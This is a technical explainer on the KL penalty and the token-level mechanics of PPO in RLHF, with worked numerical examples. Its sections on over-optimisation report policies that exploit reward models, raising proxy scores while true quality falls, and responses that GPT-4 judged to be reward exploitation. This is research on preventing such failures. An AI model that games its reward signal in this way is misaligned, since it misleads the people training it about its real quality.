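$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, and Q(s, a) is the total reward, minus future penalties, that the best policy would earn after writing a. The sum now has only 50,257 terms, but each Q depends on everything that could follow. Brown and colleagues trained a network to estimate Q and derived the policy from it. In tests with one-billion-parameter models, their method did about as well as PPO on the objective, and a language model judge chose its responses more often.

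PPO needs neither Z nor Q, because it improves the policy in small steps using sampled responses. DPO also avoids computing Z, which cancels when the method compares two responses to the same prompt.

### How much variety the penalty preserves

In the exact solution, every response that the reference policy could generate keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto one response or a few. This guarantee is weak in practice, because at β = 0.1 the first response in the example keeps a probability of about five in a billion, and a run would almost certainly never sample it.

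The solution also preserves the reference policy's relative probabilities among answers that earn the same reward. Suppose a model solves a maths problem by a familiar method 90% of the time, by an unusual but correct method 1% of the time, and wrongly the other 9%. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, then as β approaches zero the familiar method rises towards 98.9% and the unusual one only towards 1.1%. *SAGE* (2026) describes this problem in training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. Because training multiplies the reference probabilities, correct answers that were rare to begin with systematically receive little probability.

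Some researchers blame the loss of variety on the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is the "reverse" KL, which averages over the policy's responses. The "forward" KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's responses. If the policy in the three-response example gives the third response every time, the reverse KL is 1.61 nats, but the forward KL is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to responses that the reference policy often writes. In experiments with verifiable rewards, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that a reverse-KL penalty led to one style of solution and a forward-KL penalty to several. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the loss of variety to the reverse KL, and argues that a forward-KL objective could in principle avoid it.

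*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term. Maximising average reward pushes all the probability towards the best response, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure, so it needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, which removes the pressure to collapse. The exact solution supports the paper's explanation, since the example policy loses variety as β falls even though the penalty's direction stays the same. But a forward penalty at the same β would resist this loss of variety more strongly, so both explanations can be right. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. In preference training, the scores differ by degrees, which changes how quickly probability concentrates.

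### Estimating the penalty from samples

PPO estimates the KL divergence from rollouts, the responses that the policy samples during training. The simplest estimate for one response is its log-ratio, the sum over its tokens of the policy's log-probability minus the reference policy's. Brown and colleagues note that, when the discount factor is 1, the divergence between whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so penalising tokens is equivalent to penalising whole responses.

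At β = 1 in the three-response example, the best policy's log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The first two are negative because the policy gives those responses less probability than the reference policy does. Together they make up 47% of the policy's samples, but the average log-ratio over its samples is still 0.32. A negative value in a small batch therefore doesn't indicate a bug, as long as averages over many responses are positive.

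Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call the log-ratio K1 and compare it with K3, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post. If ρ is the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's, then

$$\mathrm{K1} = -\log \rho, \qquad \mathrm{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

The average of ρ over the policy's samples is exactly 1, so the extra ρ − 1 doesn't change the estimate's average. It also makes every value zero or positive, because log ρ is never more than ρ − 1. In the example, K3 is 0.77, 0.00 and 0.35 for the three responses. Its average is again 0.32, but its standard deviation is 0.26 instead of 0.77. This makes K3 a good way to measure drift, though using it to train the policy is riskier.

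### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

There are two common ways to apply the penalty. PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward. The software treats the penalty as a fixed number, like the reward model's score, and raises or lowers the probability of the sampled text accordingly. GRPO popularised adding the penalty to the loss, so that backpropagation differentiates the estimate itself. The true gradient of the divergence is

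$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

which is what K1 in the reward produces on average. The other combinations give different gradients, even though K1 and K3 both estimate the divergence correctly. Shah and colleagues credit two earlier papers from 2025, one by Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos and one by Zhang and colleagues, with pointing out that some of these choices are biased.

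The earlier two-response model shows how large the errors can be. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. A single weight, z, controls the first probability. At this point, raising z increases the divergence at a rate of 0.222, so a correct penalty pushes z down with that strength. The table compares the average gradient from each combination with what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models with that combination.

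| Estimator and position | Average gradient (correct value 0.222) | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | Stable, best performance |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable, weaker performance |

K1 does not work as a loss term because the reference policy's log-probability does not depend on the weights being trained. Its gradient is therefore just the gradient of log π, which averages to zero, so the term adds noise without effectively penalizing the policy.

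Subtracting K3 from the reward moves the policy in the wrong direction here, further from the reference policy. K3 is 0.10 for the common response and 0.58 for the rare one, so subtracting it penalises the rare response more and makes it rarer.

Using K3 in the loss does at least move the policy toward the reference. Its average gradient at each token is that of the forward KL, which may be why training with it is stable. GRPO users who think they are applying a reverse-KL penalty are in effect applying a penalty closer to the forward KL.

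Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with a simpler relative of PPO. At β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward performed better than using K3 in the loss. The average relative gains for Qwen were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and for Llama they were 16% and 4%. Larger values of β lowered performance under both arrangements.

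These results favour PPO's original arrangement, but they come from tasks where a program checks the answers, so the penalty didn't have to guard against a reward model's errors. The match with the true gradient also holds only while the current policy generates the responses. PPO usually makes several updates on each batch, and some systems generate responses with a copy of the policy that is several updates old. In tests with such an older copy, every combination was biased, but putting either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised runs that became unstable without a penalty.

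### Choosing β

Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their main runs. These values are much smaller than the β of 1 in the three-response example, but real responses have many tokens to spread the change in odds across. At β = 0.05, a one-point gap in reward multiplies a response's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token in a 48-token summary.

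A published β is only a starting point, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward model's scores and the length of the responses. It doesn't fix the amount of drift either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

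$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The error $e_t$ is the fraction by which the measured divergence differs from the target, and "clip" limits it to 20% in either direction. Suppose β is 0.1, the target is 6 nats, and the measured divergence is 9 nats. The raw error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which clipping reduces to 0.2, so the new β is 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. If the divergence were 5.7 nats, the error would be −0.05 and β would fall to 0.0995.

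No single step can change β by more than 2%, so one noisy measurement has little effect. The controller can still double β in 35 steps at the maximum rate. The style runs processed two million episodes in almost 2,000 batches of 1,024. Their KL targets were 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for positive ones.

The controller makes runs comparable, but someone still has to choose the target. A fixed β has fewer parts and lets the policy drift further when the reward gain is large enough to pay for it. In either case the only way to know whether the setting is right is to compare policies at several levels of drift using something other than the reward model. (PPO's clipping rule doesn't replace this choice, because it limits the change in each update and not the total.)

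The choice of reference policy matters as much as β. Ziegler and colleagues used a language model with no supervised training on the task, after sharpening its probabilities so that it wrote better samples. Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised summarisation model, so the penalty kept the policy close to a model that could already summarise. Others periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained. Shah and colleagues mention earlier work in which such resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. Each reset also allows the policy to drift further from the original model.

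### What happens when the policy drifts too far

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different value of β, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, labellers liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences. One policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference policy, or more than 5 nats per token over a 48-token summary. At 5 nats per token, a typical token is about 150 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy.

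This is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring it closely takes many judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores. Except in one set of runs, they used PPO without a KL penalty.

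The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fitted it well:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d) = d\,(a' - b' d)$$

The constants a and b are fitted to each reward model. (b is β in the paper, but it is unrelated to the penalty.) For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the slope is zero. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the score peaks at 20 nats and is back at its starting level by 148 nats. Under this formula, the gains are always gone at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

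"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose the form of its best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats of KL, and the curve correctly predicted results at 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same score, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to a safe divergence for the other.

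Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the peak was higher and came at a larger divergence. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data changed nothing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

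Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the gold score lags behind the proxy score, the first of which is ordinary noise. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a third of true quality's variance, then on average only 75% of any gain in the proxy score is real. Such noise slows the improvement but can't reverse it. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses outside the range of the proxy's training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this problem.

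### Whether the penalty helps

In separate runs, Gao and colleagues varied β, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A larger β only made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping it early. The penalised policies did earn higher proxy scores at the same divergence, but with no gain in quality. The exact solution suggests why, because π\* has the highest average reward-model score of any policy at its divergence, but its formula doesn't include true quality.

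The penalty therefore gave the researchers a stopping point but not a better policy for a given amount of drift from the reference policy. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to PPO's settings, and that two reward models may share errors that a person and a reward model would not. The result is also compatible with the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a penalty, since a long run can end that way if nobody stops it.

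If the peak depends on the reward model, a new reward model should move it. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that the constants stay the same in every round. Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement learning curve fits the results of DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

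More recent work has looked for a better signal than drift in the output probabilities. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2025) measures how much the total size of a model's internal values shrinks in its last layer, which it calls energy loss. Energy loss rose during PPO in all the models tested, and most on responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model. The paper's method, EPPO, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the change in energy loss relative to the SFT model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that EPPO won and lost on Llama3-8B with GPT-4 as judge; the rest were ties.

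| EPPO against | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 72 – 9 | 69 – 11 | 62 – 14 | 81 – 9 |
| PPO, no penalty | 76 – 7 | 78 – 10 | 68 – 12 | 66 – 13 |
| PPO, KL penalty | 59 – 11 | 46 – 21 | 51 – 20 | 57 – 18 |

EPPO did better than PPO with a KL penalty on all four test sets. The table also contains indirect evidence that the ordinary penalty helps. On the first three sets, EPPO beat unpenalised PPO by more than it beat the SFT model, which suggests that PPO without a penalty had made the model worse. EPPO's margin over PPO with a KL penalty was much smaller. Miao and colleagues compared finished policies, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same divergence, so a penalty that works mainly by stopping the policy's drift early enough could produce both results.

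## The PPO update, token by token

PPO makes several passes over each batch of scored responses. It then discards the batch and samples a new one, because the policy has changed since it wrote the old responses. In pseudocode, the full loop looks like this:

```
for each batch of prompts x:

    # Sample responses and record everything needed later
    y        = policy.sample(x)
    old_logp = policy.log_prob(y | x)         # one number per token
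    ref_logp = reference.log_prob(y | x)
    old_v    = value_model(x, y)              # prediction before each token

    # Score, and build one reward per token
    score    = reward_model(x, y)             # or -1 if y never ended
    r        = -beta * (old_logp - ref_logp)
    r[last]  = r[last] + score

    # Estimate advantages, working back from the last token
    next_A, next_v = 0, 0
    for t from last down to first:
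        delta  = r[t] + gamma * next_v - old_v[t]
        A[t]   = delta + gamma * lambda * next_A
        next_A, next_v = A[t], old_v[t]
    target = A + old_v
    A      = (A - mean(A)) / std(A)           # over the whole batch

    # Learn from the same batch several times
    repeat 4 times:
        ratio       = exp(policy.log_prob(y | x) - old_logp)
        policy_loss = -mean(min(ratio * A, clip(ratio, 1-eps, 1+eps) * A))
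        v           = value_model(x, y)
        v_clipped   = clip(v, old_v - eps_v, old_v + eps_v)
        value_loss  = mean(max((v - target)^2, (v_clipped - target)^2))
        update policy on policy_loss, value model on value_loss

    # Discard y and everything computed from it
```

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with open models. It used β = 0.05, γ = 1, λ = 0.95, four passes over each batch, and a clipping range of 0.2 for both the policy and the value model. Ziegler and colleagues treated the whole batch as one minibatch, so their four passes gave four updates.

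The recorded log-probabilities must describe the distribution that produced the tokens. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang et al., 2023), a Hugging Face walkthrough of OpenAI's 2019 code, notes that the code divides the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, before computing log-probabilities. In an informal test without this step, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The walkthrough adds that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to stay off. With dropout on, an unchanged policy gives the same token a different log-probability each time, which adds random errors to the KL penalty and to the comparison between the old and new policies.

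The −1 in the pseudocode is the score given to responses that reach the length limit without an end-of-sequence token. The reward model learned to give scores only at that token, so its output anywhere else is meaningless. A fixed low score replaces that output and discourages rambling, but it works as a penalty only if finished responses usually score higher. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a supervised model's finished summary scored −3.4, so for that prompt a score of −1 would have rewarded the policy for not stopping.

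### Why the plain gradient is noisy

Suppose the policy writes a three-token response. Its log-ratios to the reference policy are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, β is 0.05, and the reward model gives the response a score of 1.0. The first token's reward is −0.05 × 0.2 = −0.010. The second token's reward is positive, 0.005, because the policy gives that token less probability than the reference policy does. The third token gets the whole score minus a penalty of 0.020, so its reward is 0.980.

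These rewards add up to 0.975. The basic policy gradient would multiply the gradient of every token's log-probability by that total. It would push up the probabilities of all three tokens with equal weight, including any that made the response worse, and it would do so even if the policy usually earned 2 on this prompt. These errors cancel over enough samples, but a batch has only one or a few responses to each prompt.

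One standard improvement is to credit each token only with the rewards from that point on, since a token can't affect what came before it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the earlier rewards add nothing to the gradient on average, so dropping them doesn't bias it. Here, though, the three weights barely change, to 0.975, 0.985 and 0.980, because almost all the reward arrives at the last token. Most of the noise reduction therefore has to come from a baseline.

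PPO's baseline is the value model's prediction, V, of the reward still to come. Because the rewards already contain the KL penalties, V predicts the score minus future penalties. The advantage of a token is

$$A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text before the token and $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is the average total reward from that point if the policy writes $y_t$ and then continues as usual. A positive advantage means that the token was better than what the policy typically does there. Subtracting V leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the same reason as the constant baseline in the earlier two-response example.

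### Generalised advantage estimation

Nobody knows Q exactly, so PPO estimates the advantage from the rewards and the value model's predictions. The estimate starts from the change in prediction at each token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the temporal-difference error. If the value model predicts 0.5 before a token and 0.6 after it, the token seems to have improved the response by 0.1, plus any reward given for that token. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the next value is zero.

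Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these errors from the current token to the end of the response, with less weight on later ones:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \dots = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, A_{t+1}$$

The second form lets the software work backwards in one sweep. With γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and value predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the three-token response gives:

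| Token | Reward | Value before the token | Error δ | Advantage | Target for the value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.010 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.447 | 0.947 |
| Second | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.205 | 0.376 | 0.976 |
| Third | 0.980 | 0.8 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.980 |

The third token's error is 0.980 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.180, which is also its advantage. For the second token, the error is 0.005 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.205 and the advantage is 0.205 + 0.95 × 0.180 = 0.376. For the first token, the error is 0.090 and the advantage is 0.090 + 0.95 × 0.376 = 0.447.

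The second token raised the prediction most, yet the first has the largest advantage because it also gets credit for most of what followed. The setting λ controls how much of this later credit reaches earlier tokens:

| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.205 | 0.180 |
| 0.95 | 0.447 | 0.376 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.385 | 0.180 |

At λ = 0, each advantage depends only on the immediate reward and two neighbouring predictions from the value model. These estimates vary little from sample to sample, but any error in the value model biases them directly. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction at that token. Shen and colleagues describe this estimate as unbiased but noisy, since it includes the randomness of every later token. Values in between reduce the noise but add some bias.

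The effect of λ = 0.95 depends on the response's length. In a 48-token summary, the error at the last token contributes to the first token's advantage with a weight of 0.95⁴⁷, or about 9%. The rest of the first token's credit has to come through the value model's predictions at the tokens in between.

Before using the advantages, most implementations "whiten" them by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps the size of the update steady even if the reward scale changes, but it can also reverse the sign of an advantage. If the three tokens above were the entire batch, their whitened advantages would be 1.00, 0.37 and −1.37, and training would lower the probability of the third token even though it turned out better than predicted. In a large batch with a good value model, the average is near zero, so only advantages close to zero change sign. The value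 targets use the unwhitened advantages because the value model has to predict rewards on their original scale.

OpenAI's 2019 code also rescales the rewards themselves in each minibatch, without shifting their average. Huang and colleagues tested this optional step and found that with it, summaries were shorter and a GPT judge preferred them less often. The examples below omit all whitening.

### Reusing a batch

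Generating responses is slow, so it helps to use each batch for more than one update. But the first update changes the policy, so later updates train on responses sampled from the old policy rather than the current one.

Suppose the old policy in the two-response model gave each response a probability of 0.5, and the new policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If the first response gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0, the average reward in the old sample is 0.5, but the new policy's average would be 0.8. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each response by its new probability divided by its old one. The weights are 1.6 and 0.4, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8.

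PPO applies it at each token. The probability ratio is

$$w_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it wrote the batch. The old policy is not the frozen reference policy. The probability ratio goes back to 1 with every new batch, while the log-ratio to the reference policy builds up over the run.

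The per-token ratio only partly corrects for the change in the policy. It accounts for the changed probability of the current token, but not for that of the text before it. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens so far, and such products quickly become extreme. If the ratio is 1.05 at each of 100 tokens, the product is about 131, and one response could dominate the batch. The per-token ratio varies much less, and it is accurate as long as the policy hasn't moved far.

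The ratio may differ from 1 even before the first update. Lambert explains that many systems use different software to sample text and to train, and differences in numerical precision give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. A common remedy is a second correction, the training software's probability divided by the sampling software's, capped so that no token gets a very large weight.

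### Clipping

If PPO only multiplied each advantage by its ratio, repeated passes could keep raising the probability of the same few tokens on the evidence of one batch. The clipped objective removes the reason to go beyond a set range:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

Training maximises L. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows the second token from the example, and the same token with the sign of its advantage reversed.

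| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.376 | 1.3 | 0.489 | 0.451 | 0.451 | None |
| 0.376 | 0.7 | 0.263 | 0.301 | 0.263 | Raises the token's probability |
| −0.376 | 1.3 | −0.489 | −0.451 | −0.489 | Lowers the token's probability |
| −0.376 | 0.7 | −0.263 | −0.301 | −0.301 | None |

At a ratio of 1.3, the good token has become 30% more likely. The objective stays at 1.2 × 0.376 = 0.451 under small changes in the ratio, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update. At a ratio of 0.7, the good token has become 30% less likely. The minimum is the unclipped value, 0.7 × 0.376 = 0.263, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability back up.

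A good token's probability ratio can fall to 0.7 because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that helps one can hurt another. Without the minimum, the objective at 0.7 would be a constant 0.301, so its gradient would be zero and it couldn't raise the token's probability again.

On the first update on each batch, every ratio is 1 (apart from numerical differences), so clipping does nothing and PPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient weighted by advantages. Clipping matters only on later updates, which are the last three of four with the settings of Ziegler and colleagues.

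Clipping stops a token from pushing its own ratio further outside the range, but one large update can still carry many tokens past the edge, so PPO also needs a sensible step size. Hugging Face measured this while comparing two versions of Adam, a standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes. After two epochs of training with the version in OpenAI's code, ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.23, and clipping affected about 0.5% of tokens. PyTorch's version took larger steps early in training, and ratios ran from 0.40 to 1.81 with the same clipping range. The difference came from how each version applies a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

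Clipping also treats rare and common tokens unequally. A token with a probability of 0.6 can reach 0.72 before its gradient stops, but a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. Lambert notes that the rare token may be a key step in a chain of reasoning, which the policy then learns very slowly. Several newer algorithms change this part of PPO:

- DAPO raises the upper limit but not the lower one.
- CISPO limits the weight on each token's gradient without ever setting the gradient to zero.
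- GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. With ratios of 1.0, 1.3 and 0.9 that mean is 1.05, so the second token would keep its gradient.

The "mean" in the pseudocode can be computed in more than one way. Averaging within each response and then across responses gives every response equal influence, so tokens in short responses count for more. In an example from Lambert, each token of a four-token response gets 1.75 times the gradient of each token in a seven-token one. Averaging over all tokens in the batch removes that difference but gives long responses more total influence. The choice can therefore change how long the policy's responses become.

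### Training the value model

The value model learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the targets in the earlier table. Each target is a corrected estimate of the reward still to come, equal to the old prediction plus the advantage. For the first token, the old prediction was 0.5 and the target is 0.947.

Many implementations clip this loss too. If $V_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction from sampling time, $\hat{R}$ is the target, and $V_{\mathrm{clip}}$ is the new prediction V limited to within $\varepsilon_v$ of $V_{\mathrm{old}}$, the loss for one token is

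$$\max\big((V - \hat{R})^2,\; (V_{\mathrm{clip}} - \hat{R})^2\big)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon_v$ is 0.2 and the prediction for the first token has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. The clipped prediction is 0.7. The squared error is 0.039 without clipping and 0.061 with it, so the loss uses the clipped error, which is larger. The clipped error doesn't depend on the current weights, so learning on this token stops until the next batch. If the prediction had fallen to 0.25 instead, the unclipped error would be larger and the gradient would pull the prediction back up. The gradient also corrects a prediction that overshoots its target. The third token's target is 0.980, so if its prediction jumped from 0.8 to 1.25, the gradient would pull it back down.

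The clipping ranges for the policy and the value model are both often 0.2. Shen and colleagues point out that the policy's range limits a ratio, which has no units, while the value model's range limits a change in reward. If the reward model's scores were ten times as large, the same $\varepsilon_v$ would be ten times as strict. Shen and colleagues call value clipping a stabilisation detail, and many implementations leave it out.

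### Two traps in a popular walkthrough

The Hugging Face walkthrough is a useful guide to OpenAI's 2019 code, but its worked example of the KL penalty could lead a reader to write a faulty program. The first problem is a sign error. The text says the penalty should discourage drift, but the example takes the policy's log-probability minus the reference policy's, multiplies it by β, and adds the result to the reward when it should subtract it.

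In the walkthrough's example, training has raised the last token's log-probability by 0.635, and the response's score is 0.4. With its β of 0.15, the printed formula, which adds the penalty, gives that token a reward of 0.495, while subtracting the penalty gives 0.305. A program that used the plus sign would reward the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues subtract the penalty in their paper, and so do Huang and colleagues in their later reproduction, which has the same lead author as the walkthrough.

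The example also has a timing problem. It shows a penalty of zero at the first update and a different penalty "after the first gradient backward pass", which suggests that the program recalculates rewards between passes. But according to Shen and colleagues, the software computes all the token rewards once, at sampling time, and holds them and the advantages fixed for every pass. This matches the walkthrough's own note on whitening, which says that with one minibatch the program needs to compute advantages only once, "since their values won't change".

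Because the penalty is fixed, it acts with a delay. If a pass makes a token much more likely, the penalty on that token doesn't grow until the policy samples it again in a later batch. Until then, only clipping and the step size limit how far the policy moves. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, every log-ratio in the first batch is zero, so that batch has no penalty.

The walkthrough also makes a smaller mistake when it says that the controller that adjusts β measures divergence from "the previous policy". The formula in Ziegler et al. uses divergence from the original language model.

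### Where the value model comes from

PPO programs often build the policy and the value model as one network with two output layers. This saves memory, but the value model's early updates, when its prediction errors are largest, can then also change the policy. Stiennon and colleagues kept the weights separate and cite an ablation (a comparison run with one feature changed) to support that choice.

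With separate weights, the value model can also start from the reward model's weights, and so from what the reward model learned about people's preferences. A shared network could do this only by giving up the policy's own starting weights. The alternative is to add a new output layer, which the 2019 code set to zero so that every prediction started at zero.

Partway through a response, however, the reward model predicts the final score poorly. Huang and colleagues print its output at each token of one summary. The numbers start at about −4.9, stay negative until just before the end, and finish at 0.65. In every response they checked, almost all the outputs before the final token were negative. A value model that starts as a copy of this network makes the same predictions. With λ = 1, the summary would count as 5.5 points better than expected at the first token. Whitening removes the part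 of this error that all tokens share, and training removes the rest. If value clipping limited the change to about 0.2 per batch, closing a gap of 5.5 would take about 28 of the nearly 2,000 batches in their run.

After training, the same network gives a running estimate of how well the response is going. Huang and colleagues say it acts like a reward model for each token. Citing earlier work, they add that initializing the network from the reward model can greatly improve the first updates to the policy.

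### Does text generation need a critic?

The value model, or critic, uses the most computing resources of any part of PPO that other algorithms leave out. The argument against using one is that preference training differs from the problems critics were developed for, such as games and robotics, where actions have uncertain effects and rewards arrive along the way. In preference training, adding a token has a known effect on the text, and the only reward before the end of the response is the KL penalty at each token. The task is therefore close to the one-step bandit problem described earlier, for which one number per response might be enough.

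Several algorithms take this view. RLOO and GRPO sample a group of responses to each prompt. Suppose four responses score 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score, so the first gets an advantage of 1.0 − 0.467 = 0.533. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the first response (1.0 − 0.6)/0.316 = 1.26. ReMax subtracts the score of a single extra response, in which the policy always picks its most likely token. All three algorithms give every token in a response the same advantage, whereas PPO used its critic to give the tokens in the three-token example advantages of 0.447, 0.376 and 0.180.

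Brown and colleagues report an argument by Ahmadian and colleagues, who proposed RLOO for language models in 2024, that the main benefit of dropping the critic is to remove bias. When λ is below 1, the critic's errors enter the advantages, and the policy learns from them. But setting λ = 1 also removes this bias while keeping the critic as a baseline, which weakens the argument. The remaining reason to drop the critic is that training a second large network is difficult and takes substantial resources. Lambert says that researchers haven't established best practices for building value functions from language models.

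Shen and colleagues estimate that the critic roughly doubles the memory and compute required, reasoning that it must be about as capable as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues needed less because they initialized the critic for their largest policy from the much smaller reward model. Group methods, however, need several responses to every prompt, while PPO can learn from one.

The evidence for keeping the critic in short tasks is thin. Brown and colleagues varied λ in a small test, and their results suggested that relying partly on value predictions helped. But they used a one-billion-parameter model, a single response per prompt and their own algorithm related to PPO, and they call their experiments preliminary. The test gives little indication of whether a critic works better than a group of four or eight responses.

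The one-step view is harder to defend for longer tasks. Suppose a model makes thirty tool calls to fix a program and fails because of a mistake in the fourth. A single advantage for the whole attempt lowers the probability of all thirty calls, including the good ones. An accurate critic's prediction would drop at the fourth call, so that call would get most of the blame. Lambert describes tool calls, running code and browsing the web as separate decisions, and expects that even discounting, which preference training switched off by setting γ to 1, may become useful again. A tool call also has an uncertain outcome, unlike adding a token to a text.

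Longer responses also make the critic harder to train. Shen and colleagues report that critics become numerically unstable in long chains of reasoning when the reward is sparse or binary. The critic has to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct, and its targets are noisy because each attempt gives only one result.

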